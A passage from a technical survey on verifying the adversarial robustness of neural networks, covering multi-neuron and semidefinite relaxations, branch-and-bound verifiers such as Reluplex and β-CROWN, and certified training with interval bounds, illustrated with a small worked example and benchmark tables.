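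h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − loᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (xₖ − loₖ)/(hiₖ − loₖ)

The sum runs over the inputs in I. Each pair of a set I and an input k outside I gives one such inequality if ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {k}) < 0.

The first neuron of the running example has two upper sides, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Their average is the upper side of the triangle. The second neuron's upper sides are h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.75, which is the true minimum.

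The gain can grow with the number of inputs. For example, a neuron might add up d inputs, each in [−1, 1]. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the sum is 0, but the triangle allows an output of d/2. The new region allows only 0 because this point is a corner of the box, so it is not an average of other points in the box.

A neuron with d inputs can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ times "d choose ⌈d/2⌉" upper sides. That is two for d = 2, 1,260 for d = 10 and about 5 × 10³⁰ for d = 100. Nobody can list them all, but a verifier can quickly find the one that a given point violates most:

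1. For each input, compute how far it lies along the way from lo to hi, as a fraction.
2. Starting with the smallest fraction, add inputs to I for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0.
3. The first input that would make ℓ(I) negative is k.

At (1, 0), the fraction is ½ for x₂ and 1 for x₁. Adding x₂ brings ℓ from 2 to 0, and adding x₁ would bring it to −2. The procedure therefore returns h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. At this point the bound equals 1, which rules out h₁ = 1.5. Sorting the inputs takes slightly more than linear time, and a refined version of the procedure takes linear time.

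Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this. OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and repeats this three times for every bound. FastC2V starts from a DeepPoly backward pass, reconstructs the neuron values that produced the bound, replaces the upper lines that a new inequality improves on, and runs the pass again. They tested both on the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. The table shows how many images each method proved robust, with the average time per image.

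| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (9 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | 259 (6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| Digits, small convolutional, ε = 0.12 | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 746 |
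| Digits, large convolutional, ε = 0.3 | 652 (7 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| Photographs, small convolutional, ε = 2/255 | 359 (3 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

FastC2V proved more images robust than the triangle program on six of the seven networks tested, in much less time. The exception was the large convolutional network, which used certified training. On the first network, even OptC2V proved robustness for only about half of the 842 images that might be robust.

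### Relaxing several neurons together

A relaxation can also cover a group of neurons in the same layer. Singh and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as k-ReLU, where k is the group size, and built it into a verifier called kPoly. Müller and colleagues followed in 2022 with PRIMA. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the target of both methods as the smallest convex region that contains the inputs and outputs of the whole group. PRIMA approximates this region to save time.

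Grouping neurons doesn't tighten the relaxation if their inputs can vary independently. Salman and colleagues proved that, when z ranges over a box, the separate triangles already form the smallest convex region for the entire layer. To benefit from grouping, the verifier therefore also needs bounds on combinations of the neurons' inputs. In the running example, these inputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2, although each can reach 2 separately.

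With this information, the two neurons together satisfy

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁

The two sides agree at the corners of the square. Both equal 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Since h₁ + h₂ is convex and the right-hand side is linear, the inequality holds across the whole square. The largest value of the right-hand side is 2, so the margin bound is again exact.

No relaxation that treats each neuron separately implies this inequality. At the input (0, 0), the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues allow h₁ = h₂ = 1, a sum of 2, while the joint inequality limits the sum to 1. The difference does not affect the original margin, but it can affect other margins. Suppose the network had a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + 1), which is always active, and the margin were 0.5 + h₃ − h₁ − h₂. Its true minimum is 0.5. The joint inequality is enough to prove this, whereas both single-neuron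 relaxations give a lower bound of −0.5.

The drawback is the number of groups, since a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The regions also become more complicated as k grows. In Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' comparison, which used kPoly's published results, kPoly proved 441 images robust on the first network in the table and 347 on the small convolutional digit classifier. OptC2V proved more images robust than kPoly on five of the seven networks. Since the two methods use different information, a verifier could combine them.

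### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation tracks the products of pairs of neuron values. It starts from the fact that h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = hz together describe a ReLU exactly, since the last condition forces h to be 0 or z. The relaxation treats every product as a separate variable and collects these variables in a matrix. Requiring them to equal the true products would make the problem as hard as before, so the relaxation only requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of neuron values, when computed from the matrix entries, can't be negative.

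In the running example, let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Adding the equations h² = hz for the two neurons gives

(s² + d²)/2 = x₁s + x₂d

On the square, the right-hand side is at most s + |d|. Because |d| − d²/2 is at most ½, we get s²/2 − s ≤ ½, so s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite program finds the same bound. This bound is tighter than the triangles' bound of 3 and tight enough to prove robustness, but it is not exact.

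The semidefinite bound is better for an L2 ball. On the disc of radius 1, x₁s + x₂d is at most √(s² + d²), so √(s² + d²) is at most 2, and therefore s is at most 2. This is the true maximum of s on the disc, while the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 2.41. However, Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than a semidefinite one, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

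The matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, which makes the computation very slow. Full semidefinite verifiers remain impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, according to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, several of the same researchers introduced SDP-CROWN, which keeps the backward pass of α-CROWN but requires each linear bound to hold only where the box of intervals overlaps an ellipsoid. For an L2 ball, this excludes much of the surrounding box, whose corners in 100 dimensions are ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

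SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids must be axis-aligned. A weight matrix usually tilts them, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses a thin, tilted one can be much larger. The 2026 method keeps the tilted shape by storing it as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid. It also replaces the semidefinite condition with a stricter one that a GPU can check quickly. After rescaling, each diagonal entry of the matrix must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any such matrix is positive semidefinite, so the bounds remain sound.

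The table gives certified accuracy for L2 balls. Training kept the first network's output from changing quickly, but not that of the others.

| Network | L2 radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | 2026 method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large, slowly changing | 0.3 | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 84% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| Digits, trained on attacked images | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
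| Photographs, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| Photographs, trained on attacked images | 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

On the last four networks, the 2026 method averaged 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with about 8 for SDP-CROWN. These gains are specific to L2 balls. Chiu and colleagues also derive a version for L∞ balls, but they don't test it in their main experiments, and they describe ordinary bound propagation as already highly effective in that case.

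### Which functions can a relaxation bound exactly?

As with intervals, a bound may be loose because of the way a network computes its function. Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the true output range on every input box. They asked whether every continuous, piecewise linear function can be computed by a network for which the relaxation is precise.

For functions of one input, tighter relaxations can give precise bounds for a wider class of functions. Every monotone function can be computed by some network that interval analysis bounds precisely, but this isn't true of every convex function. With DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation, such a network exists for every monotone function and every convex one. Whether these two relaxations can do the same for every piecewise linear function was still open in 2023. Multi-neuron relaxations can, using a network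 with a single hidden layer, if they may consider groups of neurons as large as necessary.

The triangle is also less sensitive to how the network computes the function. For example, |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2ReLU(x) − x. On [−1, 1], the triangle gives the correct minimum of 0 for both. DeepPoly with a lower slope of 0 gives 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

With two or more inputs, the triangle relaxation is imprecise even for max(x, y), which is monotone and convex. The obvious network computes this function as y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y lie in [0, 1], the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle is also imprecise for every other finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y).

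They conclude that single-neuron relaxations are "fundamentally limited", but their theorem concerns only exact bounds. The 2019 theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev implies that, for any desired accuracy, some network approximates max(x, y) with triangle bounds that accurate. The theorem on exact bounds also applies only to relaxations that depend on z alone, which excludes the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. One of these, ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, immediately gives the correct maximum of 1.

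*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations also cannot give exact bounds for all ReLU networks, even if they use the smallest convex region for every layer. It proves the same for relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers at once, and for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

For example, let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], and let the next layer compute the smaller of the two as h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The output is always 0, because at least one of h₁ and h₂ is 0. But the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, so any convex region for the first layer also contains their average, (½, ½). The second layer maps that point to ½, so the relaxation must include ½ as a possible output.

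Rewriting the network can remove this error. The 2024 paper proves that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network for which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. No such guarantee is possible with single-neuron relaxations. Because verification is NP-hard, this result is unlikely to lead to a fast exact method. The paper also shows that if a verifier divides the problem into convex pieces, it needs fewer pieces to reach an exact answer with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones.

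## How do current verifiers combine fast bounds with case splitting?

A verifier that splits the problem into cases can overcome the limits of any single relaxation, but each further split can double the number of cases. Most progress since 2017 has come from bounding each case faster and needing fewer cases.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues used on the collision-avoidance networks, splits cases as rarely as it can. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. Here, a solution is a counterexample, which consists of an allowed input that violates the property and the neuron values that input produces.

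Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method keeps a value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, its input z and output h, and temporarily allows their values to violate h = max(0, z).

Suppose it looks for a counterexample in the running example at ε = 1.5, which requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.75. All variables start at 0, and one possible run is:

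1. The sum is too small, so Reluplex raises h₁ to 2.75.
2. Now h₁ doesn't match z₁, which is still 0, so it raises z₁ to 2.75. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂, the inputs have to move too, for example to (1.5, 1.25).
3. This makes z₂ = 0.25 while h₂ is still 0, so it raises h₂ to 0.25. The sum is now 3.

All constraints hold, so (1.5, 1.25) is a counterexample, with a margin of −0.25. Reluplex found it without splitting.

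Repairs can also undo one another forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and, when the count reaches five, splits it into an active and an inactive case. It keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, which often determines whether other neurons are active or inactive without a split. If the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, it can undo the last three at once, a technique known as conflict analysis.

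General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex at the time. On eight simple queries about two of the networks, Gurobi solved three in a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. According to Katz and colleagues, Gurobi was fast whenever it needed no case splits and timed out whenever it did. Reluplex still needed many splits on harder properties. For one property, its proofs on 41 networks took 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours in total.

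Its successor, Marabou, also looks for a consistent assignment. It measures progress by the "sum of infeasibilities", the total amount by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints. When the sum reaches zero, the assignment is a real counterexample.

### One loop for many verifiers

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound, and so is Planet, another SMT-based verifier from 2017. MIP solvers run branch and bound internally, so the same loop describes them too:

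```
open = {the whole perturbation set}
while open is not empty:
    take one case out of open
    compute a lower bound on the margin in this case
    if the bound is above zero:
        drop the case
    else if a trial input in this case has a negative margin:
        return "not robust" and the input
    else:
        choose a split and put both halves into open
return "robust"
```

A verifier must choose which case to take next, how to bound it, and how to split it. Reluplex bounds a case with a relaxation that limits h from above only by h ≤ u, with no sloping upper side. In the running example at ε = 1, this lets h₁ + h₂ reach 4, which is no better than intervals. Planet uses the triangle relaxation, which lets the sum reach only 3.

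Bunel and colleagues treated the methods as one loop, which let them exchange parts between methods. Planet computes its relaxation only once, while their verifiers recompute every neuron's range in each case, where the ranges are narrower. On 188 collision-avoidance properties, their best version settled 98.40% with a limit of one hour per property, while Reluplex settled 79.26% with a limit of two hours.

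Their verifier averaged 1.81 seconds per case, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex, 0.017 for a MIP solver and 0.0015 for Planet. It still performed best overall because its tighter bounds settled cases earlier, leaving far fewer to examine. Properties that held or failed by a small margin took longest with every method.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

The running example shows both kinds of split, now with triangle relaxations.

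Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 gives two boxes. On the right half, each neuron's input lies in [−1, 2], so the upper side of its triangle is h ≤ ⅔(z + 1). Adding the two neurons' bounds gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4/3 · (x₁ + 1), which is at most 8/3, or about 2.67. On the left half, the inputs lie in [−2, 1], and the same calculation gives at most 4/3. Both bounds are below 2.75, so two boxes are enough to prove the property, while ReluVal, with its weaker bounds, needed seven.

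Splitting on neurons takes three cases, as it did with Neurify: h₁ inactive, both active, and h₁ active with h₂ inactive. In each case, h₁ + h₂ is at most 2.

Input splitting needs fewer cases here only because the margin is large. If the constant in the margin were 2.01 instead of 2.75, the same three neuron cases would still prove the property, since each has a bound of 2. But a square box of side w in the corner at (1, 1) has a bound of 2 + w/2, so w would have to be below 0.02, which would take many rounds of bisection.

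Splitting the input box narrows the ranges of neurons in every layer at once, and each piece is still a box, so every bounding method can handle it. Input splitting, which ReluVal uses, suits controllers with a handful of inputs, while neuron splitting, which Neurify uses, suits image networks.

Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time. The choice may matter less than expected, even with few inputs. On the collision-avoidance networks, Bunel and colleagues gained little from simply splitting inputs instead of neurons. Most of the benefit came indirectly, because splitting inputs produces boxes, which let them use a fast bound to try every possible split.

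### How β-CROWN uses a split

Bound propagation is much faster than solving a linear program, but it can give a worse bound after a neuron is split. If the margin in the running example were 1 + h₁, it could never be less than 1, and a relaxation with lower slope 0 would prove this. Splitting on h₁ anyway gives an active case in which the margin is 1 + x₁ + x₂. The backward pass minimises this over the whole square and gets −1, at the input (−1, −1). But h₁ is inactive at that input, so the input doesn't belong to the active case. The split has made the bound worse, and no neuron is left to split.

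Branch and bound with plain bound propagation is therefore incomplete, as *Fast and Complete* pointed out. Its verifier called a linear-programming solver when it had to check whether a case was possible. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the split in the backward pass.

The smallest example is to find the largest value of x on [−1, 1], given that x ≤ 0. The answer is 0, but bound propagation considers only the interval and returns 1. Now take any number β ≥ 0. When x ≤ 0, the term −βx cannot be negative, so

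x ≤ x − βx = (1 − β)x

The largest value of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is |1 − β|. With β = 0 the bound is 1, with β = ½ it is ½, and with β = 1 it is 0, which is exact. With β = 2 it is 1 again. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best value and stop at any time.

In a network, each split neuron gets its own β. When the backward pass for a lower bound on the margin reaches a split neuron, it subtracts βz from the expression if the case requires the neuron to be active and adds βz if the case requires it to be inactive. Neither change can raise the expression anywhere in the case, so the bound remains valid. For the margin 1 + h₁, choosing β = 1 turns 1 + z₁ into 1, the correct minimum.

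The β values are dual variables, like the slopes α, and gradient ascent adjusts both together. As in α-CROWN, the neuron ranges can also tighten during this optimization. Wang and colleagues found that their bounds were generally tighter than those of typical linear-programming verifiers that include the splits.

The multipliers also let the verifier rule out impossible cases. Suppose two neurons have the inputs x and x − 0.5, and a case requires the first to be inactive and the second to be active. No x satisfies both. If both conditions have the same multiplier β, the pass adds βx and subtracts β(x − 0.5), which raises the lower bound by 0.5β. A large enough β lifts the bound above zero, and the verifier drops the case.

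### Thousands of cases at once

All the cases in a search use the same network and differ only in their neuron ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can send them through each layer as a batch, in a single matrix operation. *Fast and Complete* fills the batch quickly by splitting on several neurons at once. For example, splitting on ten neurons turns one case into 1,024.

The linear programs of a general MIP solver are poorly suited to GPUs, but the solver may need fewer cases because it solves each relaxation exactly and adds its own inequalities. In Bunel and colleagues' tests, a verifier had to choose between processing each case quickly and computing tight bounds. Optimised bound propagation on a GPU gives fairly tight bounds quickly.

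With one GPU, the verifier in *Fast and Complete* was about 30 times as fast as basic branch and bound with linear programs. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to three orders of magnitude faster than such methods on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems and timed out less often than the other GPU-based verifiers then available.

Both speed-ups are relative to verifiers that solve a linear program for each case, so they don't measure the advantage over a commercial MIP solver. That advantage depends on the network. On Liao and colleagues' 500-ReLU classifier, for example, a full MIP did as well as α,β-CROWN, though with more time per image. Akinwande and colleagues state that MIP encodings do not scale to large networks.

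A case-splitting search that reaches its time limit still gives a valid bound, the lowest of the bounds for all its cases, just as RefineZono's MIPs do when stopped early. Run with a time limit, β-CROWN certified more images than a leading semidefinite verifier, in about a thousandth of the time.

### Choosing the next neuron

A poor split near the start of the search wastes the most computation, because the verifier has to repeat the same work in both halves. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of rules for choosing splits, each requiring more computation than the last.

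BaBSR, from Bunel's group, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses these estimates only to shortlist neurons. It then tries splitting each one, bounds both resulting cases and picks the best. Marabou's pseudo-impact rule picks the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the sum of infeasibilities.

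Lookahead branching tries out two levels of splits instead of one. This takes more time, so Davis and colleagues use it only for the first five levels or rounds of the search and then return to the usual rule. To compare candidates in Marabou, they count the neurons that become stable in each half. If these numbers are a and b, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1)

A split that stabilises nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each half scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to finish both halves, and the harder half takes up most of the running time.

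| Verifier and usual rule | Problems | Total | Solved with usual rule | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, BaBSR | Neuron activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 |
| Marabou, pseudo-impact | Networks in computer systems | 120 | 82 | 94 |
| Marabou, BaBSR | Digits, two layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 |
| α,β-CROWN, FSB | CIFAR-10, residual network | 72 | 59 | 60 |
| α,β-CROWN, FSB | TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 129 | 130 |

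In Marabou, lookahead helps a lot on some problems and not at all on others. In α,β-CROWN, it solved only two more problems across six networks, though it cut the time for proofs that needed branch and bound by 15% to 24% on average. FSB already looks one level ahead, which probably leaves less to gain. Lookahead can also slow down easy problems. With it, Marabou took 2.48 seconds on a problem it had previously solved in 0.22 seconds, while its time on a hard problem dropped from 538 seconds to 66.

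Trial splits can also determine whether other neurons are active. If a neuron's input is positive in both halves of a trial split, that neuron is active in the whole case, so Marabou never has to split on it.

The usual search computes a bound after every split, although most of these bounds are still negative. BMiner, the tool presented in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), saves time by fixing several neurons at once and bounding only the resulting case. If it proves that case, it goes back along the path of splits to find the earliest point at which the proof works, since a case with fewer splits covers more inputs.

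This relies on bounds rising with each split, but a bound can drop because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes in every case. On four of five test networks, the bounds never fell along at least 97% of the paths, and on the fifth they never fell along 72%. Across 500 problems on these networks, BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network.

### Cutting planes, clipping and learned conflicts

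A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every solution of the exact problem satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. An example is the joint inequality from the previous section, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁. GCP-CROWN (2022) generalises β-CROWN so that the backward pass can use any such inequality, with a multiplier for each. In the running example, adding h₁ + h₂ − 1 − x₁ to the relaxed margin with multiplier 1 gives 1.75 − x₁. Its minimum is 0.75, so a single cut gives the exact answer without splitting. Good cuts are hard to find, but GCP-CROWN can take them from a MIP solver, which generates them routinely.

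BICCOS (2024) derives cuts from cases the verifier has already proven during the search. Suppose two neurons have 0–1 variables a₁ and a₂ in the MIP encoding, each equal to 1 when its neuron is active. Once the verifier has proven the case in which both neurons are active, no counterexample can have a₁ = a₂ = 1, so it can add the cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. This cut excludes some real inputs, but no counterexamples.

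A cut that excludes only the combination of splits in a proven case does little for the rest of the search, because every open case already differs from that combination in at least one split. BICCOS therefore looks for splits that the proof did not need and drops them from the cut. If a proof with ten splits still works with three of them, a cut with only those three also rules out many combinations that the verifier has not reached yet.

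NeuralSAT does something similar with logical clauses instead of inequalities. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a combination of bound computations with conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind modern Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers. If the bounds show that a counterexample cannot have neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive, NeuralSAT records the clause "3 is inactive or 7 is active". Whenever it later sets neuron 3 to active, it can also set neuron 7 to active without bounding the case where neuron 7 is inactive. Reluplex's conflict analysis belongs to the same tradition.

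Clip-and-Verify (2025) shrinks the region left to search. The backward pass gives a linear lower bound on the margin, which is 0.75 − x₁ in the running example. Any counterexample must make this bound negative, so it must have x₁ > 0.75, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. On the remaining strip, each neuron's input lies in [−0.25, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The new triangles give h₁ + h₂ ≤ 20/9 ≈ 2.22. This proves the property after two bound computations and no splits. Constraints from neuron splits can clip a region in the same way.

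### Functions other than the ReLU

A ReLU splits naturally at zero because it is linear on each side. Smooth functions such as tanh have no such point, and the multiplications in a Transformer involve two varying quantities. GenBaB, which α,β-CROWN also uses, extends branch and bound to these operations. It splits the range of an operation's input at a chosen point, computes new bounding lines for each part and enforces the split with β multipliers.

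Splitting tightens the linear bounds on a product xy. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the error of these bounds can reach 4. Splitting the range of x at zero reduces the maximum error to 2, and splitting both ranges reduces it to 1. A ReLU's relaxation becomes exact after one split at zero, but no finite number of splits makes the relaxation of a product exact, because each part still has some error. A verifier can still prove a property that holds by a comfortable margin, but it may need very many splits if the margin is tiny.

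### How far splitting can reach

Many problems need no splitting. In Davis and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN first attacked the network, then tried bound propagation alone, and began branch and bound only if both failed. Proofs that needed splits made up 20 of the 60 solved problems for the CIFAR-10 residual network and 117 of the 130 for TinyImageNet.

When splitting is necessary, the number of cases depends heavily on the first bound. Suppose each split raises the bound by 0.1. A first bound of −1 then requires ten levels of splits to reach zero, or about a thousand cases, while −2 requires twenty levels and about a million cases, and −4 requires forty levels and about a trillion. Because each level doubles the number of cases, a GPU that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more levels in the same time.

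Tighter relaxations and splitting work best together. When Chiu and colleagues added branch and bound to their ellipsoid-based method, its lead over the best earlier methods grew from 17–57.5 percentage points to 27–63.5 on networks trained without limits on how quickly the output can change. They also note that splitting, cutting planes and clipping typically become less effective as the radius grows, because more neurons are unstable and each one's relaxation is looser.

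## Why does training decide whether a network can be certified?

Two networks with the same architecture can resist attacks about equally well even though a verifier can prove far more about one than the other. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained two versions of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs. The first learned from attacked images (adversarial training), and the second also learned from computed bounds. At ε = 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, was 73.26% for the first version and 70.71% for the second. A branch-and-bound verifier, run for up to 600 seconds on each of the first 500 test images, certified 1.2% of them for the first version and 64.4% for the second.

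### How weights widen the bounds

A few more unstable neurons can make verification a hundred times slower, because seven extra levels of splits multiply the number of cases by 128. A neuron is more likely to be unstable when its input range is wide. Large weights widen the computed ranges, even where their effects cancel in the network's output, because interval arithmetic adds up their absolute values.

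To see the effect in the running example, let the weight on x₂ vary:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂)
margin = 2.75 − h₁ − h₂

The original network has w = 1. For every w from 0 to 1, the true minimum on the square is 0.75, but the bounds differ:

| w | True minimum | Linear relaxation, 0.75 − w | Intervals, 0.75 − 2w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
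| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All these networks are equally robust on the square. Interval arithmetic is enough to prove this when w = 0.25, but w = 1 requires splitting or a tighter relaxation.

### Training for stable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to be easy to verify as well as robust. They found that sparse weights, many of them exactly zero, were enough to make some intractable verification problems tractable. Training for stable ReLUs then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

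The bounds l and u of a stable neuron have the same sign, so their product lu is positive. Training can therefore encourage stability by adding a penalty such as −tanh(1 + lu) to the loss for each neuron. The penalty is close to 1 for a neuron with range [−2, 2] and close to −1 for one with range [0.5, 4.5]. A neuron only has to be stable within the ball around each image. It can still be active for one image and inactive for another, so the network as a whole doesn't become linear.

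Sparse weights help because they narrow the ranges. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) points out that a ReLU never widens an interval, so a range that pruning has narrowed in one layer stays narrower in later layers. Training the pruned network further could enlarge the remaining weights again. The measured ranges were still much narrower afterwards, though this isn't guaranteed. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds the interval bounds to the training loss as a penalty.

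### Training on a bound

Certified training goes further and uses the bound on the margin as the quantity to improve. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for margins m₁, m₂, … over the rival classes is

L = ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

A robust classifier should have a low loss at the worst input in the perturbation set. Finding that input is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate the loss there. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, and this can be lower than the worst-case loss. Certified training computes the loss from a lower bound on each margin. Since the loss falls as the margins rise, this value, called the verified loss, is never below the true worst-case loss.

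In the running example with w = 1, the loss is 0.06 at the original point and 0.39 at the worst input, (1, 0). The interval bound of −1.25 gives a verified loss of 1.50. Certified training minimises the verified loss by gradient descent, which shrinks w to 0, where the verified loss equals the true worst-case loss of 0.39. Adversarial training does not change w, because the margin at (1, 0) is 0.75 whatever w is. However, at w = 0 the network ignores x₂, so certified training reduces accuracy if x₂ helps to classify other inputs.

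Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that training on interval bounds could beat more sophisticated methods. With the right loss and schedule, the network adapts until its interval bounds are tight. The loss combines the ordinary and verified losses:

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss)

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the training schedule, which may begin with a few passes over the data using the ordinary loss alone. Then, during a ramp-up phase of hundreds of passes, ε rises gradually to its final value while κ falls from 1 to 0.

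Without a gradual increase in ε, the intervals can be so wide that the easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink all the weights. A ten-class network that ignores its input has perfectly tight bounds and a verified loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, but it is useless as a classifier. Later work shortened the ramp-up by choosing starting weights that make the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer. Some of it also dropped the gradual change in κ, which Kaulen and colleagues found was a mistake, because the best results came from giving the ordinary loss more weight for longer.

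### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Networks trained with tighter relaxations have usually turned out worse than those trained with intervals. This is surprising because a tighter relaxation should restrict the network less during training. In the table above, for example, the linear relaxation proves robustness for any w below 0.75, while intervals prove it only for w below 0.375.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) attributes this to how the bounds respond to small changes in the weights. Gradient descent works best if the loss changes smoothly, but CROWN's bounds can jump when a neuron's lower slope switches between 0 and 1. For example, a network might have the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x + b), where x lies in [−1, 1]. If b is slightly below zero, CROWN uses slope 0 and gets the correct minimum, 0.5. If b is slightly above zero, it uses slope 1 and gets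 about −0.5. The loss jumps from 0.47 to 0.97, although the true minimum hasn't changed. Gradient descent then raises b further, away from the better bound just below zero. Interval bounds give 0.5 in both cases, so their loss doesn't jump.

DeepZ avoids these jumps because its slope, u/(u − l), changes continuously. But in deeper layers, l and u depend on the slopes of all earlier layers, so a small change in an early weight can greatly change the final bound. On digit classifiers, Jovanović and colleagues found that CROWN had more discontinuities than the other relaxations and that DeepZ's bounds were highly sensitive from very early in training.

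If this explanation is right, making the loss smoother should allow tighter relaxations to train good networks. De Palma cites a 2025 method by Balauca and colleagues that does this with Gaussian smoothing, which averages the loss over small random changes, turning a jump into a slope. He also cites evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions.

Mao and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that training with intervals brings a network's interval bounds closer to its true output range, while other training does not. In the running example, the true range of the margin has width 2 and the interval range has width 2 + 2w, so the ratio of true width to interval width rises from ½ to 1 as w falls from 1 to 0. Both explanations can be true, since one is about how easily training finds good weights and the other is about which weights it finds.

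CROWN-IBP, from 2020, is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and a backward pass for the final margin, and moves to pure intervals during the ramp-up. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned it on CIFAR-10, it worked best with some weight left on the backward pass at ε = 2/255, but with almost none at 8/255.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

The most successful recent methods use a loss between the one from an attack and the one from intervals.

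SABR computes interval bounds on a small box around an adversarial input instead of on the whole ball. Suppose an attack on the running example finds (1, 0), and the small box has radius 0.2. The box is centred at (0.8, 0) so that it stays inside the square. Each neuron's input is then at most 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.35 and the loss is 0.53, compared with 1.50 for the full square.

TAPS splits the network into two parts, training the first with interval bounds and the second with attacks. Interval bounds overestimate the loss and attacks underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel.

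MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average:

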